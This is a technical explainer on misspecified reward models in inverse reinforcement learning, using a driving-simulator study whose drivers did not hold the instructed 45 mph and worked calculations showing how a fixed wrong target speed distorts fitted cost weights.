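# Misspecified reward models in inverse reinforcement learning when demonstrators ignore the stated task objective

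## How a cost function is inferred from behaviour, and where the instruction enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a person or other agent is trying to achieve from a record of how they act. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with a programmer writing down a score and a machine searching for behaviour that scores well. Suppose an experimenter asks a driver to hold 20 m/s, about 45 mph, but the driver settles at 23 m/s. A researcher later fits an IRL model to the recording, and the only speed specified in the model is 20 m/s. The fitted number does not measure how much the driver cares about speed, although it appears to, and anyone who takes it at face value will misjudge the driver.

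The driver in this example is the demonstrator, the person whose recorded behaviour the researcher fits the model to. IRL methods represent what a demonstrator wants with a reward function, which scores every state or action, or a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Driving models often use costs, so lower scores are better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the problem of inferring these functions from behaviour to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell. Control engineers call much the same problem inverse optimal control. Economists arrived at it separately and call it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economics and IRL now use closely related mathematics.

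### Features, weights and choices

A cost function for driving is usually a weighted sum of features, which are quantities a researcher can compute from the recording, such as the squared distance from the lane centre or the squared acceleration. The weight on a feature sets how much it counts. The cost function in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (Jensen, Luster and colleagues, 2022) has five weights, which cover lane position, obstacles, speed, acceleration and turning rate.

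A cost function alone does not predict what anyone will do. For that the researcher needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns costs into action probabilities. The Boltzmann choice model is one of the most common:

P(action | state) = exp(−cost of the action) / sum of exp(−cost) over all available actions

The modelled driver is more likely to take actions with lower costs, but every action has a nonzero probability. Jensen and colleagues calculate an action's cost from the control effort and the state the car would reach after a fixed preview time, which is how far ahead the modelled driver looks.

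Suppose a driver travelling at 23 m/s can either keep the pedal still and be at 23 m/s at the end of the preview time, or ease off and be at 22 m/s. Let speed be the only feature, with cost C·(v − 20)² and C = 0.1. Keeping the pedal still has a cost of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, and easing off has a cost of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Since exp(−0.9) is about 0.41 and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, the model gives easing off a probability of 62% and keeping still 38%. These probabilities depend only on the difference of 0.5 between the two costs, so adding the same amount to both would not change them.

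Fitting reverses this calculation by estimating C from the driver's recorded choices. Suppose the recording contains a hundred such moments, and the driver eases off in 62 of them. For each candidate value of C, the researcher adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hundred choices. The total is −69.3 for C = 0, −66.4 for C = 0.1 and −77.1 for C = 0.3. In maximum-likelihood fitting, the researcher chooses the value with the highest total, here about 0.1. Jensen and colleagues prove that when the cost is a weighted sum of known features and the preview time is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so an optimiser cannot get stuck on a peak lower than the highest one.

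Rawat and Rust describe two explanations for the randomness in a demonstrator's choices, both of which lead to the Boltzmann formula. In the economists' version, the demonstrator always picks the best action, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the observed choices follow the formula. In the machine-learning version, the agent has a direct preference for mixing its actions. One can fit a model without choosing between these explanations, but the choice affects how one interprets the weights. Many versions of the formula also multiply the cost by a number, β, which is large when behaviour is nearly deterministic. Because β and the weights enter only as a product, the data cannot distinguish a driver with strong preferences and erratic execution from one with mild preferences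 and consistent execution. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, set β to 1, as do many others. A large weight then means strong preference, low noise, or both.

### The target speed comes from outside the data

The speed term in the example was C·(v − v_tgt)², where v_tgt is the target speed. Fitting estimates C from the data, but a person sets v_tgt beforehand, and it stays fixed regardless of the data.

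Jensen and colleagues set the target speed to the 45 mph given in the task instructions, but their drivers did not keep to it. Wu and colleagues used a speed feature of the same form with recordings of real roundabout traffic, and set the desired speed to the speed limit. Nobody had instructed those drivers, but a speed limit is a sort of instruction, and using it this way assumes that every driver wants to travel at that speed.

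The driver who likes 23 m/s keeps the pedal still in 90 of the hundred moments. With 20 in the formula, any positive C makes easing off the likelier choice, which is the opposite of what the driver did. If negative weights are forbidden, as is common, the best fit is C = 0. With 23 in the formula, the same hundred choices give a C of about 2.2. C measures how strongly the driver corrects towards the speed in the formula, so it measures how much the driver cares about speed only if that is the speed the driver prefers.

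The procedure of Wu and colleagues scores whole trajectories instead of single actions. It adjusts the weights until the average value of each feature under the model matches its average in the recordings. Drivers with different preferences can have the same average. The speed feature, squared distance from 20, averages 9 for a driver who holds a steady 23 and also for one who spends half the time at 17 and half at 23, although the first has a firm preferred speed and the second seems to have none.

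A designer can instead take the target from the demonstrators. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, recorded ten pairs of people driving small single-seat vehicles down office corridors, and built a cost out of deviations from preferred values. Here too, IRL supplied only the weights. The preferred speed on the straights, computed from the drivers' median speeds, was 1.09 m/s. This was too low, because a governor capped the vehicles at 1.24 m/s and the recordings could not show how fast people would have liked to go. Morales and Ferreri therefore set the planner's preferred speed to the cap. A target drawn from behaviour also needs checking, though it at least starts from what people did.

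### Three objectives, and three places for an error

The inference involves three different objectives. The instructed objective is what the experimenter asked for, which in the example is to hold 20 m/s. The demonstrator's own objective is the one they actually pursue, and in the example its cost is lowest at 23 m/s. The fitted objective is the researcher's estimate, C·(v − 20)² with C at its fitted value. In the example the fitted value of C is zero, so the fitted objective assigns the same cost to every speed and matches neither of the other two.

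A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as normal in IRL and doubt that anyone will ever write a fully correct model of how human preferences produce human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. Misspecification can enter in three places.

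The first is the reward class, the set of cost functions that the fit may return. If the class consists of C·(v − 20)² for every C ≥ 0, it contains no function with its minimum at 23. Fixing the target at the wrong value is primarily an error in the reward class, so neither more data nor tracking uncertainty about C will correct it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) makes this argument about robots that learn from physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot's objective cannot represent that distance. The usual methods infer which of the available objectives the push supports without checking whether any of them is right, so the robot learns something she did not mean.

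The behavioural model can also be wrong. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last possible day. After she has waited six days, a model that treats her as rational but noisy assigns very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs and pleasures too much weight, never does. When Alice finally does the work, the first model treats the whole record as noise and provides almost no information about what she wanted.

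The inference can also go wrong when the model misrepresents what the demonstrator perceives or believes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the walker knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. Jensen and colleagues assume that the driver knows the state of the car, or at least the parts of it that matter for the choice. If the speedometer shows 20 when the car is doing 23, a driver who perfectly obeys an instruction to drive at 20 will produce the same data as one who prefers 23. The target in the formula is then correct, but the assumption about what the driver could see is wrong.

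Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these is to blame. Rawat and Rust point out that with |S| states and |A| actions, a complete record of choice probabilities fixes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, while rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together contain many more unknowns. Researchers therefore have to assume some of the unknowns to infer the rest. Usually they assume that beliefs are accurate and infer the rewards, but Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that does the reverse. It takes the reward as known (one for winning the game, zero for losing it) and infers what servers believe about their own serves.

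A researcher who gives participants an instruction sheet may be tempted to treat part of the reward as known in the same way. Researchers can safely assume that a tennis professional wants to win the game, but it is much less safe to assume that a volunteer in an experiment wants to drive at exactly 45 mph. Rawat and Rust warn about a related shortcut, in which the researcher fixes the reward of one action in every state. If the fixed values are wrong, the remaining rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

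### Ways to depart from an instruction

People fail to follow instructions for several reasons, which affect the inferred model differently. A driver may rank the instructed speed below other goals, such as staying in the lane through a bend. If that driver still prefers 20 when no other goal conflicts with it, a small weight C describes this ranking reasonably well. A driver who prefers another speed, say 23, can produce the same small C, but it then wrongly implies a weak preference for 20. Someone else may take "hold 20" to mean anything between 18 and 22. No single target is right for that person, because the true cost is flat over the range and rises only outside it.

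The remaining cases involve no disagreement with the instruction. The driver may misread an instrument, misunderstand the request (for instance, by taking 20 as a minimum), or be unable to comply. Inability appears in Morales and Ferreri's data as a sharp spike in recorded speeds at 1.24 m/s, caused by the vehicles' governor. They describe the spike as a property of the vehicle and "not a preference". If their model had included faster options that the vehicles could not deliver, they would have mistaken the spike for a dislike of going faster. Steinhardt and Evans list this mistake, assuming that an agent can take actions it cannot, among their pitfalls.

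Demonstrators can depart from an instruction for several reasons at once. Morales and Ferreri asked pairs to ride side by side and hold a conversation. The pairs were side by side 53% to 56% of the time in a clear corridor and 34% to 36% of the time with cones in the way. These shares depend on the researchers' definition of side by side (the partner within 25 degrees of level and less than 2 metres away), which is stricter than what most people would mean. The cones account for some of the time the pairs spent out of position. But even in the clear corridor, the pairs switched every few seconds between riding level and riding on a diagonal, and position along the route explained less than a tenth of the variation between the two.

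### What people do with a fitted cost

How much this matters depends on what the inferred cost function is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish researchers who want to imitate behaviour from researchers who want to understand preferences. The first group can accept a false cost function as long as the imitation is good. However, Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can imply identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour once the environment changes, so good imitation in one environment may not carry over to another.

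A learned reward function can help an automated car anticipate what a particular human driver will do. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes models that do this by placing the function inside a simulated rational driver. If the weight on speed is zero, the simulated driver gains no reward from speeding up again after slowing for a bend, whereas the real driver would go back to 23.

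Researchers also read the weights as a description of the person. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits separate reward functions to individual drivers and interprets one overtaking manoeuvre as the choice of a driver who values speed over ride comfort. By the same interpretation, the driver in the example has no interest in speed, which is nearly the opposite of the truth.

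The last use of a fitted cost is to control a machine. Morales and Ferreri use the cost they fitted, with some weights adjusted by hand, to control their simulated vehicles, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes using a cost learned from human drivers to make automated cars drive more like people. A car controlled by the example driver's fitted cost would have no preferred speed. If a researcher tried to fix this by raising C by hand without changing the target, the car would hold the instructed 20 m/s, which the human driver never did.

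## A driving-simulator study whose drivers did not keep the instructed speed

The driver who settles at 23 m/s is invented, but the instruction to hold 45 mph comes from a real experiment at Purdue University. In 2022, Jensen and colleagues took a cost function that included the instructed speed and fitted it to the experiment's recordings. In at least half of their fits, the weight on speed was zero to three decimal places. They were trying to predict how people steer and brake around obstacles, but they found the problem with speed along the way and reported it plainly.

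### The task

Luster and Pitts (2021) first described the experiment in *A Preliminary Investigation into Learning Behaviors in Complex Environments*. Six final-year engineering students, with between one and seven years of driving experience, used a fixed-base simulator with three large screens, a smaller one for the dashboard, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a 4.8 km stretch of two-lane road at night, under street lights, with no other traffic. An old tyre lay in their lane at the start of each of four S-bends, hidden until they rounded the curve. The experimenters had them steer with only their non-dominant hand to make a familiar task harder. Five students drove the course three times and one drove it four times, for a total of 19 trials and 76 encounters with a tyre.

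Luster and Pitts told the students to stay within their lane and drive at a constant 45 mph. When they met a tyre, they were to move into the opposite lane as quickly as possible, then return and resume 45 mph. Jensen and colleagues word the speed instruction as keeping as close as possible to 45 mph at all times. Under either wording, a driver would not know which instruction takes priority when two conflict, for instance when 45 mph feels too fast for steering one-handed through a bend.

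### From the instructions to a cost function

Jensen and colleagues turned the task into a cost with five weights, A to E:

cost = A·(distance from lane centre)² + B·exp(−(distance to tyre)²/0.3²) + C·(v − 20)² + D·(acceleration)² + E·(turning rate)²

The 0.3 is the tyre's diameter in metres, and 20 m/s is 45 mph, rounded. The first three terms apply to the car's state at the end of the preview time, with the action held constant until then. The last two apply to the action itself, on the assumption that drivers dislike hard braking and sharp steering. At every moment the modelled driver chooses among roughly 400 actions, each combining an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² with a turning rate between −0.5 and 0.5 radians per second.

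The weights cannot be negative, so a driver who tends to move away from 20 m/s gets C = 0, like the driver in the earlier example. The restriction is harmless for A because hardly anyone wants to be far from the lane centre.

The cost function also omits part of Luster and Pitts's instructions. The tyre term falls below 2% of its peak at 0.6 m from the tyre, so nothing in the formula moves the car into the opposite lane, and the lane term penalises it for being there. A student who swerved fully into that lane, as instructed, would tend to lower the fitted A. Here the formula omits an instruction that the student followed, whereas for speed it includes one that the drivers did not follow.

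Jensen and colleagues' proof that the likelihood is concave takes only a few steps. The model gives the driver's chosen action at any moment a log-probability of

−(cost of the chosen action) − log(sum of exp(−cost) over all actions)

Once the recording and the preview time are fixed, the distances, speeds and accelerations in this expression are known, and only the weights are unknown. The first part is then linear in the weights. The second part, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, behaves like a smoothed maximum of several straight lines, which curves upwards. Subtracting it makes the expression concave, meaning that it curves downwards. The total is a sum of such expressions, one for each moment, so it is also concave.

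Because of concavity, the zeros cannot be the result of an optimiser stopping in the wrong place. With 20 in the formula, no positive C would have given those encounters a higher likelihood. But the proof of concavity covers only the search for weights, and it holds even when the number in the speed term is wrong.

### The 76 fits

Jensen and colleagues fitted the five weights separately to each encounter with a tyre, using preview times of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. The 1.2-second preview, which corresponds to looking 24 metres ahead at 20 m/s, fitted best in 72 of the 76 encounters (94.7%). They did not try longer previews, which might have fitted better still.

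| Weight | What it applies to | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Distance from lane centre | 0.248 | 0.544 | 0.939 |
| B | Closeness to the tyre | 0.000 | 16.349 | 110.864 |
| C | Difference from 20 m/s | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| D | Acceleration and braking | 0.000 | 1.416 | 11.827 |
| E | Turning rate | 14.233 | 40.782 | 99.543 |

The weights have different units, so one cannot compare their sizes. E is large partly because turning rates in radians per second are small numbers. If Jensen and colleagues had recorded speed in km/h, every C would have been about thirteen times smaller for the same driving. The median of zero does not depend on the units, but to know whether 0.025 is small, one has to work out what a driver with that weight would do.

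### What a speed weight of 0.025 means

Take a driver doing 24 m/s, which is 4 m/s too fast, on a clear and straight piece of road. Let C be 0.025, the 95th percentile, and D be 1.416, the median. If the driver accelerates at u (negative for braking), the speed after the 1.2-second preview is 24 + 1.2u, and the speed and acceleration terms add up to

0.025·(4 + 1.2u)² + 1.416·u²

The total is lowest at u = −0.12/1.452, or about −0.08 m/s². Because the total is quadratic in u, the Boltzmann model spreads the driver's actions in a bell curve around this value, so the modelled driver brakes at about 0.08 m/s² on average. At that rate the excess speed would take more than half a minute to halve, on a course that takes four minutes to drive.

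Even this slightly overstates the correction, because the bell curve extends beyond the model's acceleration limit of 1 m/s². With that limit, the average acceleration is about 0.06 m/s² and the standard deviation is about 0.5 m/s², so the pull towards 45 mph would be hard to notice when watching the modelled driver.

The calculation combines quantiles from different fits, and there may be no encounter in which C was 0.025 and D was 1.416. However, the choice of D matters little. The average braking is 0.01 m/s² with D at its 95th percentile, and still only about 0.09 m/s² with D at zero, the lowest value allowed. Comparing the hardest braking in the model with the hardest acceleration removes D altogether, since D penalizes both equally. With C = 0.025, the driver who is 4 m/s too fast is only about 1.6 times as likely to choose the hardest braking as the hardest acceleration. With a C that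 rounds to zero, as in at least half the encounters, the two are practically equally likely.

A few encounters must have looked different. *Using Artificial Potential Fields to Model Driver Situational Awareness* (Jensen, Luster and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on the same trials, reports a mean of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.056 for C. It describes fitting one model per trial, which would give 19 values. But 19 non-negative numbers with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.05, so the figures probably summarise the earlier paper's 76 fits. If so, at least one fit had a C above 0.2, and the student in that encounter was correcting towards 45 mph far more strongly than in the calculation above. Neither paper identifies the student or describes what was happening on the road.

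### Predicted positions and predicted speeds

To test the model, Jensen and colleagues excluded two trials in which the driver hit a tyre. For each of the other 17, they fitted the weights to the first two encounters and used those weights to simulate the last two, with 100 simulated drives per case. They then measured how far the median simulated position at each moment lay from the path the student had driven.

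The median error was 0.06 m after one second, 1.1 m after ten seconds and 0.8 m after twenty. The largest error at any of the times checked was 2.4 m, in a lane 3 m wide. Speed was less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.1 m/s after one second, 1.3 m/s after ten and 2.5 m/s after twenty. In some of the plotted examples the speed error reached 4 m/s, especially where the student accelerated quickly.

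The simulated car could have the wrong speed and still score well on position because of how Jensen and colleagues measured it. They used the distance from a point to a path, which takes no account of when the student passed that point, so a simulated car that followed the real one's path but was well ahead of it would score perfectly. If the speed error grew steadily to 2.5 m/s over twenty seconds, always in the same direction, the simulated car would end up about 25 metres ahead of or behind the real one. This may not matter for the shape of a path around an obstacle, but it would for an automated car that has to judge whether a human driver will reach a junction first.

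The small error after one second is also weak support for the model, because the simulation starts from the student's true speed and no simulated driver can change speed by more than 1 m/s in a second. When C is zero, almost nothing in the cost function favours speeding up over slowing down on a clear road, so the model predicts roughly that the current speed will continue. The error after twenty seconds then largely measures how much the students' speeds changed in that time.

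### Why the students may not have held 45 mph

Jensen and colleagues report observing directly that the drivers did not keep the instructed speed, so this finding does not depend on the fitted weights. They concluded that the students gave the speed instruction low priority and concentrated on keeping their lane and avoiding the tyres. The weights are compatible with this. With A at its median and C at its 95th percentile, the penalty for being 4 m/s off the instructed speed equals the penalty for being 0.86 m from the lane centre. With a C that rounds to zero, the same speed error is penalised no more than being about 12 cm from the centre.

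Jensen and colleagues also suggested that the choice of speed depends on things their cost function leaves out, such as the driver's confidence or the overall level of risk in the situation. They proposed testing other forms of the risk function and said that the framework might be adapted to infer a driver's "true reward function". In their first explanation, the speed term has the right target but the students did not care much about it. In the second, the term itself is wrong, because a confident driver and a nervous one entering the same bend each have a speed they want, which need not be 20 m/s. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

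The fitted weights cannot distinguish indifference to speed from a firm preference for another speed, because both can produce a C near zero, as the next section shows. Telling them apart takes a further test, such as fitting the target speed along with the weights, but Jensen and colleagues kept the target at 20 throughout. The non-negativity rule may also have set C to zero for some students whose unrestricted fit would have been negative, a sign that they were heading for a different speed. The published quantiles do not separate these students from those with no pull in either direction.

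Jensen and colleagues noticed that the model tended to underestimate speed around sharp turns, which is mild evidence that the students were not simply indifferent to their speed. Indifference should have produced errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that the students were doing something deliberate there. Jensen and colleagues think they probably let the car run towards the edge of the lane, which takes less steering and allows a higher speed. If so, part of the speed error comes from the lane term, which penalises any departure from the centre. Jensen and colleagues did not say how large or how frequent the underestimates were.

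None of the papers on the experiment includes a summary of the speeds the students drove, but Luster and Pitts report that each drive lasted approximately four minutes. Covering 4.8 km in exactly four minutes takes an average of 20 m/s (45 mph), the instructed speed. If "approximately" means between three and a half and four and a half minutes, the averages could range from about 18 to 23 m/s. It is therefore unlikely that the whole group drove much faster than instructed. Speeds that rose above 45 mph in some places and fell below it in others would fit the figures better. If the speeds did vary this way, it would be wrong to describe the students as preferring one other speed or as completely indifferent to speed, and any single constant in the speed term would be wrong too.

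The choice of data may also have lowered C. The 76 fits used the driving around each tyre, where the road bends and the driver has to swerve and recover with one hand. A driver who does care about 45 mph is most likely to depart from it temporarily there, and the instruction to "resume" the speed afterwards more or less implies this. The straights before each bend would give a fairer measure of preferred speed.

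Some students may also have been unaware of how fast they were going. A person steering one-handed through a dark bend may not look at the dashboard often. Luster and Pitts tracked the students' eyes but analysed only their gaze at the lane ahead and the tyre, so their results do not show how often anyone checked the speedometer.

### Other evidence about these six drivers

Ortiz, Thorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Within-Driver Variability in Driving Dynamics During Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, analysed the same experiment without assuming any cost function. For each student, they took twelve recordings of the student driving past a tyre, each covering about 18 seconds of position, speed and heading, and measured how much each of the first eight differed from the last four as a group. The difference shrank steadily for three students, which Ortiz and colleagues interpret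 as learning, and showed no trend for two.

The sixth, Participant 2, became more consistent over the first four passages and less consistent over the next four. This student had steered with both hands throughout the first drive, contrary to the instructions. Ortiz and colleagues attribute the pattern to a poor understanding of the instructions and a loss of attention that the experimenters had noticed during the session. At least one of the six, then, apparently misunderstood an instruction much easier to follow than the one about speed, and for that student a low C could have little to do with priorities.

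Ortiz and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the two students who showed no trend may have had no incentive to improve, or may have been acting on their own idea of what the study was for. They had no way to check either explanation, but both could easily explain why drivers did not keep the instructed speed. A student who thought the experiment was about dodging tyres, and had nothing to gain by watching the speedometer, would have had little reason to hold 45 mph.

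Learning also complicates any fitted weight. Luster and Pitts found that four of the six drivers passed farther from the tyres in later drives than in their first, and the other two passed closer. Jensen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by fitting each encounter separately, but each set of five weights therefore rests on a short piece of driving. The 76 fits also come from only six people, all engineering students at one university, so the spread of C across the fits is weak evidence of how drivers in general treat an instructed speed.

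### Later use of the fitted model

In the follow-up, Jensen and colleagues used the same cost function, with the target speed still fixed at 45 mph, to try to tell from the controls alone whether a driver had noticed the tyre. They computed the probability of the driver's actions under the model with and without the tyre term, and updated the odds between the two versions as the car approached. In one encounter that ended in a collision, the estimated probability that the driver was unaware of the tyre rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 about a second before impact. In another, where the driver steered clear, it fell below 0.1 about a second before the car passed the tyre.

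Jensen and colleagues selected four examples, including those two, and had no independent record of what the drivers had seen. The method takes the cost function as known and infers the driver's perception from it, so an error in the cost function can produce a false conclusion about perception. The speed term probably did little harm here, because Jensen and colleagues used the mean weights, and with C at 0.011 the term hardly affects which actions the model predicts. A larger C with the same wrong target would be riskier, because it would make a driver's ordinary accelerations look improbable under both versions.

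They list the poor modelling of speed changes and the small number of participants among the limitations of the follow-up, and say they planned to study how experienced drivers decide to accelerate or brake. The *Publications* list on Emily Jensen's website, which runs to 2024, contains no such study and no new fit of these recordings with the target speed left free. Her work on human operators after 2022 is about people piloting drones and measuring how well they carry out each part of a task.

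## A calculation of what a wrong target speed does to the fitted weights

This section uses a simplified version of Jensen and colleagues' cost function that is easy enough to work through by hand. It has a speed term and an acceleration term, and it sets no limit on how hard the driver can brake or accelerate. The drivers are invented, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism and is not a re-analysis of real recordings.

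### From a cost function to a straight line

A driver at speed v chooses an acceleration u. After the preview time δ the car will be travelling at v + δu, so the choice costs

cost = C·(v + δu − v_tgt)² + D·u²

Let e be the present speed error, v − v_tgt. Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain u gives

cost = S·u² + 2Cδe·u + C·e², where S = C·δ² + D

The last term is the same for every action and makes no difference. Completing the square in the other two gives

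cost = S·(u + k·e)² + terms without u, where k = C·δ/S

Under the Boltzmann model, the driver's accelerations therefore follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean −k·e and variance 1/(2S). The gain, k, is how strongly the driver corrects the speed. With a gain of 0.35, the driver brakes on average at 0.35 m/s² for every 1 m/s above the target. S describes how tightly the accelerations cluster around that average. Given k and S, the weights are C = k·S/δ and D = S·(1 − k·δ).

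*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses the same kind of bell curve as an approximation for reward functions of other shapes. Under this approximation, a reward function is likely if the recorded behaviour lies close to one of its peaks and the peak is steep. The approximation is exact for the quadratic cost here. A wrong target speed puts the peak in the wrong place, where a steep peak would make the recorded actions very improbable, so the best fit is a flatter one.

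The straight-line rule also holds when the driver plans over many steps. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that plan this way with quadratic costs and linear dynamics. At each step the best action is still a multiple of the state, determined by the weights alone, plus a constant that also depends on the target. The average acceleration in the driving model, −k·v + k·v_tgt, has the same form. Fixing v_tgt therefore fixes where the line crosses zero, and only its slope can then be fitted to the data.

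### Fitting a line through a fixed point

Because the accelerations are Gaussian, fitting C and D by maximum likelihood amounts to a regression. The researcher plots each recorded acceleration against the speed error at that moment and finds the best straight line through the origin. Its slope is −k, and the scatter around it gives S.

Forcing a regression line through the origin can change its slope a great deal. UCLA's *What is regression through the origin* gives an example with reading and writing scores, on tests designed to have a mean of 50. An ordinary regression gives 0.55 extra writing points for each reading point, plus a constant of about 24. If an educator assumes that someone with no reading ability would score zero in writing, and so removes the constant, the slope rises to 0.99. R², a common measure of fit, also rises, from 0.36 to 0.97. This doesn't mean the line fits better,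 because without a constant the software measures variation from zero instead of from the average score.

The forced slope is a weighted average of the slope within the cloud of points and the slope of the line from the origin to the cloud's centre. The test scores are centred near 50 on both axes, so the second slope is about 1, and it gets most of the weight because the cloud is far from the origin. For a driver cruising at 23 m/s when the formula's target speed is 20 m/s, the centre is at a speed error of 3 m/s and an acceleration of zero. The line from the origin to that point is flat, which pulls the fitted gain towards zero.

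To put numbers on this, suppose the driver prefers a speed v* and follows the same rule as the model, with v* in place of v_tgt. The average acceleration is then −k·(v − v*). If the recorded speeds have mean μ and variance σ², least squares gives

fitted gain = k·[σ² + (μ − v*)(μ − v_tgt)] / [σ² + (μ − v_tgt)²]

When v_tgt equals v*, the fraction is 1 and the fit is right. For a driver who has settled at the preferred speed, μ equals v*, and the formula becomes

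fitted gain = k·σ² / (σ² + Δ²), where Δ = v* − v_tgt

The fit approaches these values as the recording gets longer. A wider range of speeds would bring them closer to k, but with a gap of 3 m/s, keeping 90% of the gain would take a standard deviation in speed of 9 m/s, which would require something like stop-and-go traffic.

### A driver who holds 23 m/s

Suppose a driver has C = 0.5, D = 1, a preview time of 1.2 seconds and a preferred speed of 23 m/s. Then S is 0.5 × 1.44 + 1 = 1.72, and k is 0.5 × 1.2/1.72, or about 0.35. The driver corrects half of any departure from 23 m/s in about two seconds. The recorded speeds average 23 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

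The researcher uses 20 as the target speed in the formula. Δ is 3, so the fitted gain is 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of the true gain, which is about 0.035. Most of the driver's corrections around 23 now count as scatter. The variance is 0.40 around the fitted line, compared with 0.29 around the true one, so S falls to 1/(2 × 0.40), or about 1.25. Converting back gives C as about 0.036 and D as about 1.20.

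The fitted weights describe a driver who is almost indifferent to speed and dislikes accelerating somewhat more than the real driver does. The real driver avoids large accelerations because they are unpleasant and because they would move the car's speed away from 23. With C close to zero, the model can represent the second reason only as a stronger dislike of accelerating, so D rises.

Smaller errors in the target speed also distort the fitted weights a lot. The table is for the same driver, and only the gap between the preferred speed and the speed in the formula varies.

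| Gap (m/s) | Share of the true gain | Fitted C | Fitted D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.075 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.036 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.014 | 1.21 |

Even a gap of 1 m/s, a little over 2 mph, more than halves C. The share of the gain that remains depends on the gap relative to the spread of the speeds, so at the same gap, a driver who keeps more closely to their own speed appears to care less about speed. If the standard deviation were 0.5 m/s instead of 1, the 3 m/s gap would leave less than 3% of the gain and a C of 0.012.

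Rescaling the feature does not help either. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset to compare the weights fairly. This multiplies the speed weight by a constant but leaves the minimum of the speed term at the speed limit.

A C of 0.036 is close to the upper end of the values that Jensen and colleagues published. But other numbers for the invented driver could have produced almost any C, so the resemblance is not evidence about their students.

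### A driver who is still speeding up

Now suppose the recording catches a driver speeding up from 20 m/s towards a preferred 24. The weights are the same as before, and the recorded speeds average 22 with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 in the formula, the fitted gain is

k·[1 + (22 − 24)(22 − 20)] / [1 + (22 − 20)²] = k·(1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6k

The gain is negative because the driver is already above 20 and still accelerating. Without restrictions on the weights, C would be about −0.13, a reward for leaving the instructed speed, which would at least alert the researcher that something is wrong. If the weights cannot be negative, the best C is exactly zero, and the driver appears indifferent to the instructed speed. D also changes, to about 0.56, because the model can only account for the driver's steady acceleration through a lower penalty on accelerating. The fitted weights therefore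 describe a driver who minds accelerating about half as much as the real one.

The sign changes when the average speed lies between the target and the preferred speed, far enough from both that the product of the two distances exceeds σ². Limits on acceleration would change the other numbers, since about a third of this driver's accelerations exceed the 1 m/s² that Jensen and colleagues allowed, but they would not change the zero value of C. With only these two terms in the cost, C is zero whenever the average product of speed error and acceleration is positive, even with equal limits on braking and accelerating.

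Something similar seems to have happened with real traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* fitted a separate reward function to each of 5,581 lane changes from drone recordings of German motorways. The speed feature was the squared difference from a desired speed. The drivers' desired speeds were unknown, so the paper used the highest speed recorded for each vehicle, in clips that lasted about 14 seconds on average.

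The fit failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. The researchers found that the optimisation could break down when it gave a positive reward to leaving the desired speed. The slope of the likelihood at the starting weights pointed strongly towards such a reward in 97% of the failed cases, but in none of the 100 successful cases they checked. This is strong evidence of where the optimiser was heading, but not of where the best fit would have been. A driver who slows behind a lorry before pulling out moves away from the highest speed in the clip, which is the reverse of the invented example.

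The optimisation failed instead of returning a negative weight because the Delft reward function has no term for effort. In the calculation above, D keeps S positive when C is −0.13, so the bell curve still exists. Without D, a reward for leaving the target speed grows without limit with distance from that speed, and the probabilities no longer add up to one. Levine and Koltun describe this case as behaviour lying in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak.

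The Delft researchers suggested that the feature may be unsuitable for real traffic, or that the fit might have worked if they had restricted the sign of the weight. Both could be true. Restricting the sign would probably have let more fits finish, but with a wrong target the resulting weight would still reveal little about the drivers' preferences.

A wrong target can also make a driver seem to care too much. Suppose the first driver, who prefers 23, joins the road slowly, and the recorded speeds average 18 with a standard deviation of 1. The driver accelerates harder than someone heading for 20 would, so the fitted gain is 2.2k, with C = 0.63 and D = 0.08. The ratio of C to D is about sixteen times too high, whereas it was about sixteen times too low when the same driver was cruising at 23. Someone comparing the two fits might conclude that they came from very different people.

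### Recordings with many samples a second

The regression assumes that the scatter in each choice is unrelated to the driver's current speed. This is reasonable if the driver makes a new choice every second or two, but it fails for a recording with many samples a second, because the speed at each sample results from the accelerations just before it.

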